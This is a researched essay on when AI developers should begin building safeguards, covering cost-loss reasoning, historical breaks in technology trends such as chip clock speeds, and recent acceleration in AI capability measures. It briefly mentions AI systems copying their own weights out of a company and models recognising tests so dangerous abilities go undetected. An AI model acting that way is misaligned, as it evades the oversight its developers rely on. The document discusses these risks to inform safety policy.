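Suppose forecasters' estimates of p range from 2% to 30%. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, they should all favor starting early, and if it is 1 in 100,000, none of them should. Of these three cases, only a chance of 1 in 10,000 makes the decision depend on whose estimate is right. A developer can therefore often decide with a poor estimate of p, as long as the whole plausible range lies on one side of C/H.

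When the range for p includes C/H, the decision depends on the average value of p, which can be far from the most likely value. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that p is 0.1%, but sees a 10% chance that the trend is about to break and p is 20%. The average is about 2.1%. If C/H is 0.7%, the developer should start early, even though the most likely value of p is well below 0.7%.

The rule works badly at the top of the table. Nobody can show that p is below 0.0007%, about 1 in 138,000, so the developer would have to take every $100 million precaution against any certain catastrophe that someone could describe. Lower in the table, the decision depends heavily on the figures in the first column, which are at least as hard to estimate as the trend.

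The rule can also require a wider margin than the formula. Suppose a model is two doublings below the threshold after an allowance for the elicitation gap, and the next test is in three months. If the developer waits for that test, the safeguard will be ready nine months from now. With D = 7 months, the model would advance only 1.3 doublings in that time, so the formula allows the wait. But if D is below 4.5 months, the model will cross the threshold before the safeguard is ready. A developer that sees a 5% chance of such a fast trend should start on the safeguard now if C/H is 0.7%.

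All this assumes that p is reliable. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the example of a 10% chance of rain, where everyone whose cost-loss ratio is below 10% should act. In doing so, these people take the forecast "at face value", with no information about its reliability. A weather service can check reliability by counting how often it rained on days with a 10% forecast. A model crosses a given capability threshold for the first time only once, so no such record exists for p.

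In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommended that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They argued that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them, because there are few past incidents to learn from and a company can exploit uncertainty to produce an artificially low estimate.

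A developer may prefer to wait for the next test before deciding. Jewson and colleagues extended the rule to this choice, using the example of an organiser who can cancel cheaply on Thursday or wait for Friday's better forecast and pay more to cancel then. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million if started now and $150 million if started after the next test, because the work is rushed. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the next test will make it act, and a 0.1% chance that the test will give no warning and a model will cross anyway. With H at $13.8 billion, waiting costs $43.8 million on average ($30 million for the safeguard and $13.8 million for a missed crossing), so the developer should wait. If the chance of a missed crossing is 1%, waiting costs $168 million on average, and the developer should start now.

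The weather example favours waiting more than most AI cases do. An organiser who cancels on Friday is just as safe from Saturday's rain as one who cancelled on Thursday. But a safeguard that takes six months to put in place may be too late if work starts one test later, even if that test gives a correct warning.

### When measurement is enough

If a model can do harm only through its users, the developer can remove most of the margin by withholding the finished model until it has tested it and, if the result is positive, built the safeguard. Progress during the testing interval and lead time then does no harm, so only the elicitation gap remains in the formula. OpenAI uses this approach for its High threshold. The developer may still lose up to L months of sales, which gives it a strong commercial reason, though not a safety reason, to prepare in advance.

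A short lead time has a similar effect after release. If a developer can switch on a filter or withdraw a model within two weeks, the margin at D = 7 with quarterly tests is one doubling, half of which is the elicitation gap.

Measurement is also enough when people can repair the harm or when each incident does little harm. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments suit risks that developers can and should prevent in advance. For risks that build up over many smaller incidents, it may be better to notice the harm and react. AI-written scams are a plausible example. Responding late to scams costs money, but each month of delay adds a limited loss, so H is small and C/H is high.

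In all these cases, the tests must still give clearly different results for dangerous and harmless models. Most tests are easier than the real task, so a poor score is good evidence that a model is safe, but a high score could come from either a safe or a dangerous model.

### When a measurement comes too late

Withholding a model from customers does not prevent harm the model can do inside the company. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) applies this to biology: a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. A developer may also use a new model as an agent in its own research for months before releasing it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends continuous tests of models in internal use, comparable to pre-release tests, and security that prevents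 an AI system from copying its own software out of the company. Continuous testing brings T close to zero but leaves L unchanged, so a model that acquires a dangerous ability during training may have no safeguard for the whole lead time.

Security added after a model's weights are stolen or published can't protect that model. Publication also affects the elicitation gap, because better prompting, tools and fine-tuning may add capabilities over several years, as Karnofsky notes. The developer of a closed model can test again and add safeguards, but the developer of a published model can't add them to copies that others already have, so e has to cover every later improvement that outsiders might make.

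Some lead times are so long that a measurement near the threshold can't give enough warning. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* estimates that protection against the most capable cyberattacks would take years of concerted effort. With a lead time of two years and the other values unchanged, the margin is 4.4 doublings at D = 7 and 7.25 at D = 4. For a threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours, the developer would have to start preparing when its models could do tasks of about two hours at D = 7, or 16 minutes at D = 4. A test at that level measures an ability with little visible connection to the danger, so the decision to act depends almost entirely on the forecast.

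Measurement also fails when tests become saturated, meaning models score so well that the results no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones. This happened to Anthropic's quick biology tests. Low scores are becoming less reliable too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. If a model performs worse because it recognises a test, e may be large, and the developer has no obvious way to estimate it.

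In any of these situations, the developer needs a test result before a model has the capability. The developer can use early-warning tests set well below the threshold, or try to predict a model's abilities before training it.

### The case for waiting for evidence

Many people object to costly rules based on harm that has not yet occurred. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples of this objection and argues against them. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, he wrote that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new regulatory regime until researchers understood the marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Bommasani and colleagues took the narrower position that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard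 of evidence.

One argument for waiting is that the probabilities are meaningless. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Casper and colleagues, say this of estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to calibrate them. This is a serious objection to the first column of the cost-loss table, but it is weaker against estimates of p over the next nine months, because developers have several years of data on how fast test results improve.

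The objection to false alarms is stronger than it may look, because the cost-loss rule produces them by design. If a developer acts whenever the chance of a crossing is 1%, then on average 99 of 100 early starts will turn out to be premature. With one such decision every quarter, the chance of ten years without a single crossing is about two in three. Outsiders would be unable to tell a well-calibrated policy from one run by people who exaggerate the danger. Staff, customers and governments might stop believing the warnings, which would make it harder for the developer to get support for an early start that turns out to be necessary.

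Early action may also entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". Koessler and colleagues thought that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely that harm was. This can make thresholds too strict, for instance if the people who would misuse a model have no access to it. They also noted that scientific advances may benefit society in ways that do not appear in company revenue, which makes it easy to underestimate the benefits that early action delays.

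Some opponents of early restrictions would rather reduce the damage that a dangerous model could do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that precaution is sometimes right, but requires a stronger justification when a restriction rests on anticipated harm, especially if investment in resilience could address the same risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, warns that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make matters much worse. Resilience lowers H for every model at once, including stolen ones. For example, Karnofsky himself suggests that tight enough control of materials and of DNA synthesis might stop a would-be attacker who had expert advice. But resilience also takes time to build, so someone still has to decide when to begin.

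Measured capabilities are also easier for outsiders to check. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks for thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed them. Forecasts do not easily meet this standard. Two evaluators who accept the same test results but expect doubling times of four and seven months would disagree by almost a factor of two about how long it will take to reach the threshold.

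### Replies to the case for waiting

Casper and colleagues reply that a record without accidents may be weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it was destroyed on its tenth, and these successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. If each launch had a 10% risk of disaster, nine successes would still happen 39% of the time. A few generations of AI models without a catastrophe are equally weak evidence against a risk of a few percent per generation, and weaker still if the next generation is much more capable.

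Casper and colleagues also doubt that the evidence will appear if policymakers wait. Companies choose what to disclose, and lawyers advise them against writing down dangers that could count against them in court. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries demanded more research in order to delay regulation. A policy of waiting for evidence therefore needs some way of producing it. This history does not show that today's calls for evidence are insincere, and Casper and colleagues caution against treating everyone who makes them as a single group.

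They propose separating rules on what developers may do (substantive regulation) from rules on how developers do it (process regulation). A ban on releasing certain models is substantive, while requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents are process rules. A lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, since those rules produce the evidence. If a government makes a company register a harmless model, the company does some unnecessary paperwork. In the cost-loss rule, C is then so small that even a low p justifies the requirement.

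A similar distinction makes it possible to combine measured triggers with early preparation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends basing measures against dangerous capabilities mainly on what models have demonstrably done. It also recommends that policymakers assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is far worse than building the means to test models too early. That reasoning is convincing for test facilities, which are cheap compared with a catastrophe, but less convincing for a long pause in training, for which C could be many billions of dollars.

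Another reason preparation may cost less than it seems, according to Karnofsky, is that strong security for model weights protects against many dangers, including some that nobody has thought of yet. A developer that builds it because of a forecast about biological weapons may still need it for another reason if the forecast is wrong. C is then only the extra cost of having the safeguard sooner, which also weakens the objection to false alarms.

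Little of this settles whether a developer should pause. Karnofsky expects that his example commitment would probably require a developer without adequate safeguards to pause once warning signs appeared. Bommasani and colleagues would presumably want strong evidence first, and Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can count against a substantive limit, though not always decisively. Koessler and colleagues describe how other industries often handle such cases with two limits. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This is stricter than the cost-loss rule, under which a developer may stop reducing the risk once C exceeds pH. If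 "grossly disproportionate" meant three times the benefit, a developer would have to pause at a third of the probability that the cost-loss rule requires.

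## How did long-running technological trends break in the past?

The formula in the previous section gives the effect of a changed doubling time, but not how often doubling times change or whether anyone can predict a change. Computer chips are a well-documented case. Processor clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, rose more than 750-fold in 25 years and then nearly stopped rising in 2004. The industry had published both its forecasts and the physics of its devices, so we can check which gave better warning of the slowdown.

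### Dennard scaling

A processor consists of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, and this takes energy. Leaving out constants, the power it uses is

P = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the frequency of switching.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers reduce every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor. A typical factor from one generation of chips to the next is 1.4. Capacitance (C) is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulator. The area falls by about half and the insulator becomes 1.4 times thinner, so C falls by a factor of 1.4. The delay of a circuit is proportional to VC/I, where V is voltage and I is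 current. All three fall by a factor of 1.4, so the delay does too, and the frequency (f) can rise by the same factor. Power per transistor is proportional to CV²f, and V² halves, so the power also halves. Each transistor takes up half the area, so the power per square centimetre stays the same.

This result is called Dennard scaling. Engineers could put twice as many transistors on a chip and run them 1.4 times faster, yet "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged". Dennard and colleagues checked part of it by building transistors at two sizes, one five times smaller than the other. After they rescaled voltage and current by five, the small transistors behaved electrically like the large ones. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) describes the rule as necessary, though not sufficient, for decades of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the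 number of transistors on a chip. Without it, heat from the added transistors would eventually have melted the chip.

If the voltage stops falling, the lower capacitance and higher frequency cancel out, and each transistor uses as much power as before. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the power used per unit area doubles.

| Change per generation | Voltage falls by 1.4 | Voltage constant | Voltage and frequency constant |
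|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | unchanged |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | unchanged | ÷ 1.4 |
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per area | unchanged | × 2 | × 1.4 |

If voltage stays constant, heat per square centimetre rises eightfold over three chip generations. Even if designers give up all gains in speed, it still rises by a factor of 1.4 each generation.

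### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate, the part that controls it, exceeds a value called the threshold voltage. Below that value a small current still leaks through, and it depends exponentially on the threshold:

leakage ∝ 10^(−Vₜ/S)

Vₜ is the threshold voltage, and lowering it by S multiplies the leakage by ten. S is about 0.06 volts at best at room temperature and usually somewhat more. Designers can't simply lower the supply voltage and keep the threshold fixed, because the current that makes a transistor fast depends on the gap between the two.

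S depends on temperature and hardly at all on size, so it doesn't shrink with the transistor. Dennard and colleagues reported this in 1974, writing that "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired". They considered dividing the operating temperature by the scaling factor, but found that the cold would upset the other scaling relations. For a factor of 1.4, a room-temperature chip would have to run at about −59 °C. They were mainly concerned about memory chips, which need low leakage. The problem was remote for processors, because the conventional transistor in their paper had a threshold of about 2 volts, and leakage could grow by many factors of ten before it mattered.

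By 2001 that room was almost gone. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) gives the projections of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a forecast to which more than 800 people from the world's chip industry contributed. For the fastest chips, the roadmap projected that the threshold would fall from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.05 in 2007, and that the leakage of a switched-off transistor would rise a hundredfold. Those two changes fit the formula with S at 0.07 volts. The insulator under the gate had also become so thin that electrons could tunnel through it. In June 2001 Intel announced an experimental transistor with an insulator three atomic layers thick (Intel, 2001).

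ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) projected that the supply voltage of the fastest chips would fall from 1.1 volts in 2001 to 0.7 in 2007 and 0.4 in 2016, but it stayed near one volt.

### The forecasts of 2001 and the cancellations of 2004

The same roadmap projected clock speeds of 5.2 GHz in 2005, 6.7 in 2007, 11.5 in 2010 and 28.8 in 2016. These figures imply a doubling about every two and a half years until 2005 and every four and a half years afterwards, so the industry expected growth to slow, but only to about half the earlier rate. Intel's forecast was more optimistic. In its June announcement, the company promised processors "approaching 20 gigahertz" in about 2007, and one of its researchers said the pace of development was accelerating.

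The news seemed to confirm this. In February 2002, Markoff reported in *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* that chip speeds were doubling in less than 18 months. Intel had part of a processor running at 10 GHz in its laboratory, while its fastest product ran at 2.2 GHz. The roadmap's previous edition had also underestimated how fast transistor gates would shrink, forecasting a length of 140 nanometres for a time when the most advanced designs had reached 90.

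Little more than two years later, Intel gave up the race. It cancelled Tejas, the next Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a related server chip, according to Burt's *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon* (7 May 2004). R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to power consumption and to trouble making high-frequency chips in Intel's new 90-nanometre process. A New York Times report quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004) added that Intel had publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall" and was disbanding one of its most advanced design groups.

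In October, Intel also cancelled a 4 GHz version of the existing Pentium 4 and stayed at 3.8 GHz. Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* described this as the end, for now, of a run that had begun with a 5 MHz processor in 1979. The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004) still predicted that Intel would probably pass 4 GHz in 2006. Intel's first desktop processor with a base speed of 4 GHz came out in 2014, and the roadmap's figure for 2016 was about seven times too high.

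### Who had seen the limit coming

Several people foresaw that power consumption would disrupt the trends in processor design, including some who made the worst forecasts. In the conference paper *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, the Intel executive Gelsinger (2001) extended the trends in transistor count, chip size, voltage and frequency to 2008 and found that power consumption would be "prohibitively large for any practical application". He concluded that "business as usual" would not work and proposed, among other things, putting several processors on one chip, which Intel turned to in 2004. Yet his paper ends by predicting frequencies of 20 to 30 GHz by 2010.

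Gelsinger's reasons seem to lie in an earlier mistake. In 1989 Intel extrapolated 20 years of data and predicted that a processor in 2000 would run at over 250 MHz, but that year's Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 GHz. Gelsinger recalled that the forecast had seemed bold and had been far too low, and he presented his new figures in the same spirit. A forecaster who has just guessed too low by a factor of six is less likely to believe a warning that the next forecast is too high.

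ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), the roadmap's chapter on the chips that push the technology forward, has the best analysis of the limit on clock speed growth. It split the historical doubling of clock speed per generation into two factors of 1.4, one from faster transistors and the other from designers doing less work in each tick of the clock. The length of a tick had fallen from 32 delays of a standard circuit element to 26 in one generation, and the practical minimum was about 14 to 16. Doing less work per tick could therefore raise clock speed by a further factor of at most 1.6 to 1.9 in total. The chapter stated that the doubling "will not continue".

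On heat, it warned that processors built with existing design techniques would exceed the power limits of affordable packages by a factor of more than 20 by the end of the 15-year roadmap. Voltage had historically fallen to 0.85 of its previous value per generation instead of the ideal 0.7, while frequency had doubled instead of rising by a factor of 1.4. Putting those figures into the power formula gives 0.7 × 0.85² × 2, or about 1, so power per transistor had stopped falling and heat per area was roughly doubling with each generation. This estimate is rough, since not every transistor switches on every clock tick, but it suggests that Dennard scaling had failed in its ideal form years before 2004, while clock speeds were still rising as fast as ever. Early processors had run well below the temperature limit, and the industry was using up that margin. The steady approach to a known ceiling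 would have been visible in a chart of power density but not in one of clock speeds.

People could therefore tell from the physics, though not from the trend line, which way the trend would turn. They couldn't tell when, because nobody knew how far better cooling, new materials or cleverer circuits would stretch the limit. *System Drivers* still assumed that clock speeds would keep rising with transistor speed. It was also unclear what the roadmap's numbers meant. Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among its tensions, and the *Executive Summary* called it "a serious mistake" to read every number as something sure to happen. The figures were partly targets for suppliers, so anyone who had used them to time a policy would have been treating an industry's plan as a forecast.

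It was also reasonable for engineers to discount the warning, because the industry had overcome earlier limits. Gelsinger noted that clock speeds had flattened once before, in the mid-1980s, until the industry switched to a different type of transistor circuit. *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)*, a keynote at the 2005 Hot Chips conference, called power challenges "neither new nor fundamental" and quoted Gordon Moore worrying about heat in 1965. This time, however, the industry had no replacement circuit ready that ran at a much lower voltage.

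### What kept growing

Transistor counts kept growing after clock speeds stalled. Gelsinger had measured a doubling time of 1.96 years for transistor counts, and he correctly predicted a billion transistors on a processor by 2010 in the same sentence as his forecast of 20 to 30 GHz clock speeds.

Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Two cores at half the frequency can do as much work as one at full frequency, if the work can be divided between them. If the lower frequency also allows half the voltage, the power formula gives 2 × C × (V/2)² × (f/2), a quarter of the original power. Making a single core larger was a poor alternative. By Pollack's rule, an observation that both Gelsinger and the roadmap cite, a new core design with twice the area gives only about 1.4 times the performance. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing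 Performance* (2011) likewise attributes the move to parallel processors to the limits on power.

The energy efficiency of computing also kept improving after 2000, but more slowly. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found in 2011 that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s, a trend now called Koomey's law. Later analysis put the doubling time after 2000 at about 2.6 years. Over a decade, the earlier rate multiplies efficiency by about 76 and the later rate by about 14.

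Whether "the trend in computing" broke in 2004 therefore depends on the measure. Programs that can't be divided among cores lost most of their yearly improvement. The work of training a neural network divides well, and graphics processors with thousands of simple cores made training far cheaper in the following years. Suppose a government in 2002 had required a safeguard once processors reached 10 GHz, because it worried about what that much computing power could do. The roadmap would have led it to expect this in about 2009. The trigger would never have fired, even though computing power per chip passed the level the government had in mind. Export controls on computers ran into this problem in practice.

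### Faster than the trend

A trend can also break by speeding up, as the fall in the cost of reading a human genome did. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked this cost since 2001, when it was about $95 million. By October 2007 it was about $7 million, having halved roughly every 20 months. Four years later it was under $8,000, a halving every five months. The sequencing centres had switched from reading DNA fragments in small batches to machines that read huge numbers of them in parallel.

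A policy might have required a safeguard once sequencing became cheaper than some level, with quarterly tests and a lead time of six months. To cover those nine months at the old rate, it would have needed a margin of a little under half a halving in cost. At the new rate, the cost would have fallen by that much in about ten weeks, before the next test.

This break also came with some warning, though again not in the trend line. 454 Life Sciences had sold a machine of the new type since 2005, but the institute's figures recorded what its centres paid, so they changed only when the centres changed equipment. Someone following the sequencing machines had about two years' notice that a break was possible, but could not tell how large it would be. The new rate did not last either. If it had continued from late 2011, a genome would have cost less than $50 by early 2015, when the actual cost was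 about $4,000.

The trend in solar power hardly broke, though it is often told as a similar story. The cost of solar panels had been falling for decades, and forecasters kept expecting the decline to slow. Rupert Way, Matthew Ives, Penny Mealy and Doyne Farmer (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* also showed yearly installations staying roughly level, while they kept rising. The agency fairly responds that its scenarios show the effect of given policies and are not forecasts, but many readers used them as forecasts.

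For a safety policy, wrongly expecting a slowdown is as serious an error as missing a real acceleration. A developer that sets a small margin because it expects progress to slow will be late if the old trend continues. Extrapolating the trend would have predicted solar costs better than the experts did, but experts who looked at heat predicted clock speeds better than extrapolation did. The difference is that, for clock speeds, the roadmap identified the quantity that was running out and roughly how much of it was left.

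### How common are large jumps?

Famous cases can't show how technological trends typically broke, because they are famous for having surprised people. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, tried to do better by examining 37 technological trends, including building height, ship size, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives. Katja Grace summarised the results in 2020.

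The group measured a discontinuity by how far a new record exceeded the extrapolated earlier trend, expressed in years of progress at the old rate. A jump had to equal at least ten years of progress to count and at least a hundred to count as large. Ten events produced large jumps that the researchers judged robust, and 53 others produced smaller or less certain ones. The most extreme jump came from the first nuclear weapons, which released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, equal to several thousand years of progress at the previous rate. The Great Eastern, a very large steamship of 1858, also produced a jump, and no one built a longer ship for about 40 years. Progress therefore does not always return to its old pace after a jump, although the simple model of a level shift assumes it does.

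About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. Many of the records cover centuries, so the yearly rate is much less alarming, at about one jump per thousand years of trend.

Both figures are probably too high for an arbitrary trend, because AI Impacts chose its trends partly for being likely to contain discontinuities. Grace treated the share of these trends that had discontinuities as an upper bound at best. For example, if only 12 trends out of 1,000 had ever jumped, but people asked for examples named all 12 and researchers added 25 ordinary trends, 32% of the collection would have jumps, compared with a true share of 1.2%. Long gaps in old records create some bias in the other direction, because they can make a jump look like gradual progress, but this bias is unlikely to be as large.

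### How far this carries over to AI

The survey's low yearly rate is less reassuring for AI than it looks, because the survey counts only enormous jumps. In the first section's invented test scores, which rose eight points a year, a jump of eight points was enough to defeat the policy. The survey would include a jump in those scores only if it were at least 80 points, and would class it as large only at 800. Nobody has measured how often technologies jump ahead by six months or a year of progress, but such jumps are surely more common than jumps worth a century.

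The chip case is more useful for showing how to anticipate a break than for estimating how often trends break. Some of what drives AI progress can be split up and counted, as the roadmap did with delays per tick. Training compute depends on money, chips and electricity, and one can estimate how long each can keep growing at its present pace. Such an estimate could warn of a slowdown in compute before it shows up in the data. It would be much less useful for predicting capability, because no formula connects compute to the ability to help build a weapon in the way that P = CV²f connects voltage to heat. Progress could also shift to another input, as it shifted from clock speed to cores in chips.

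Accelerations are harder to anticipate by this method because a new technique may exist only in a laboratory, whereas a limit is visible in existing technology. The sequencing machines were on sale two years before sequencing costs collapsed, and physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first bomb. Outsiders could follow the progress in sequencing, but they could not follow the work on fission once wartime secrecy began. AI developers often use new methods internally before they publish or sell anything based on them, so a regulator's position may be closer to that of outsiders before the bomb.

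## Have AI capability trends already broken?

Clock speeds nearly stopped rising, but AI progress has so far sped up. Most public measures show faster progress starting in 2024. The ECI and METR's time horizon now show very similar rates of progress, but they show different rates before the speedup, so they give different estimates of the size of the break.

### Two lines through the ECI

Epoch AI analysed 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and picked out the 17 that had set a new record on the ECI. It fitted two straight lines joined at a break, tried 5,000 dates for the break and kept the date that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

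Two lines always fit the data at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the two fits on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The criteria favoured two lines by factors of 13.5 and 5.7, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

That whole interval lies before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, yet Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models. The mismatch probably arises because the method requires the lines before and after the break to meet, so it can't allow for a jump and places the break too early. In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted a separate line to each type of model, which gave the 14 and 6 points a year mentioned in the first section. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and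 the non-reasoning line at 132.6. These lines meet only if they are extended back to February 2024, before anyone had released a reasoning model.

On this reading, both kinds of trend break happened together. The slope more than doubled, and a level shift added 4.7 points, equal to almost nine months of progress at the old rate. The shift alone would have used up nearly all the progress that the developer in the earlier example had allowed for.

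### The time horizon

METR's time horizon has doubled about every seven months over the long run, but about every four months more recently. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's fit for the period after 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. The time horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every 210 days, and about sevenfold if it doubles every 129 days. METR's reported doubling time of 196 days for the whole series is an average over both periods.

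In the case worked out earlier, a developer sized its margin for seven months but got four, and its safeguard arrived 3.9 months late.

The two series can be compared using the rule of thumb that 5 ECI points equal one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon should double about every 130 days, which is almost exactly what METR measured. The figures agree partly because the rule came from comparing the same two series. For the earlier period, 8.3 points a year corresponds to a doubling time of about 220 days, close to METR's figure, while 6 points a year corresponds to about ten months. The 6-point figure comes from a trend line that starts with GPT-4 in 2023. The speed-up is therefore between 1.4-fold, which Epoch AI found in the time horizon from October 2024, and a little over twofold, depending mostly on the baseline.

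### Eight curves on four measures

A bend in a line can also be part of a smooth curve, and the first ECI analysis did not test for that. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for it by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code under tight restrictions.

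| Curve | What it implies about progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | The rate never changes |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, a new rate, or both |
| One line, or two with a break chosen from the data | At most one change of rate |
| y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The rate rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law, with a power above 1 | The rate rises, at a pace that depends on the power |
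| Exponential | The rate eventually multiplies by a fixed factor every year |
| Hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite on a definite date |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so the researchers scored each curve on data it had not been fitted to. For the ECI, they first fitted all eight curves to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve missed the later scores. Then they added the next model, refitted the curves and measured again, a method called expanding-window validation. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead, which is close to the lead time of many safeguards. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Their main conclusions held in all four.

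On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, progress had clearly sped up relative to a single trend line. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across the three measures. The reasoning line started with a jump and then rose roughly two to three times as fast as the non-reasoning line.

Separate lines probably did so well partly because developers released both types of model for several months. GPT-4.5, one of the last leading models without reasoning, scored 137.6 on the ECI in February 2025. That is only two points above the old line, and five points below what the reasoning model o1 had scored two months earlier. A curve that depends only on the date cannot fit both. The comparison also suggests that a change in method, not just the passage of time, produced the faster progress. But it doesn't show which change was responsible, because several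 happened within a few months. Developers began to have models use more computation when answering and write out their reasoning, and to rely more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a score). Epoch AI's September analysis also counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its two groups largely correspond to an earlier and a later period.

The growth rate is still uncertain, because several accelerating curves predicted individual measures about as well as the separate lines. In some cases, leaving out a single model changed which curve ranked first. Suppose a score rose 14 points last year. It may have risen at a constant rate, or the rate may have climbed steadily from 10 to 18 points a year. Halfway through the year, the two curves differ by only one point, which is less than the usual uncertainty of two or three points in each direction on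 a single model's ECI score. Over the next two years, however, the first curve predicts a gain of 28 points and the second a gain of 52. A developer that needs six months to prepare can tolerate this uncertainty, but one that needs two years to secure its weights can't.

WeirdML was the exception. A single line fit its data best, with no sign of acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on these conditions. This would explain the result if the acceleration were limited to skills that developers train for. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone unnoticed.

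### Claude Mythos Preview: a jump or a new slope?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it generally, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The company fitted a two-piece line to its models' scores on AECI, its internal version of the ECI, and the second piece was steeper. Some outside analysts concluded that Anthropic had made many months' worth of progress in about two months. Others replied that a larger training run could explain a one-off gain.

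A two-piece fit cannot reliably separate these possibilities when the surprising model is the last one. In the first section's invented example, a level shift of six points takes the score from 110 to 118 in one quarter, although the underlying rate is still two points a quarter. But a line through the last three scores rises five points a quarter, 2.5 times the old rate, and a line through the last five rises 3.2 points, 1.6 times the old rate. The apparent new slope therefore depends on where the analyst places the break, and the underlying slope may not have changed.

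Developers use more compute nearly every year, and that growth is already part of the trend. A large training run therefore produces a one-off gain only if it uses more compute than the trend predicts, for instance because a developer does it a year earlier than it otherwise would have. Progress should then be slower for a while.

The evidence from later models is mixed. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic released in June, scored 162.5 in Epoch AI's data, when the trend line was at 162.0. If Mythos Preview had achieved the same score in early April, it would have been about three points above the line, or two and a half months ahead, and well within the 90% range for the next record. On an index that includes every developer, this would have been a modest surprise. Anthropic's own models improved faster, gaining 12.5 points in the six and a half months between Claude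 Opus 4.5 and Fable 5. Part of that gain was catching up, since Opus 4.5 was three points behind the record when it was released.

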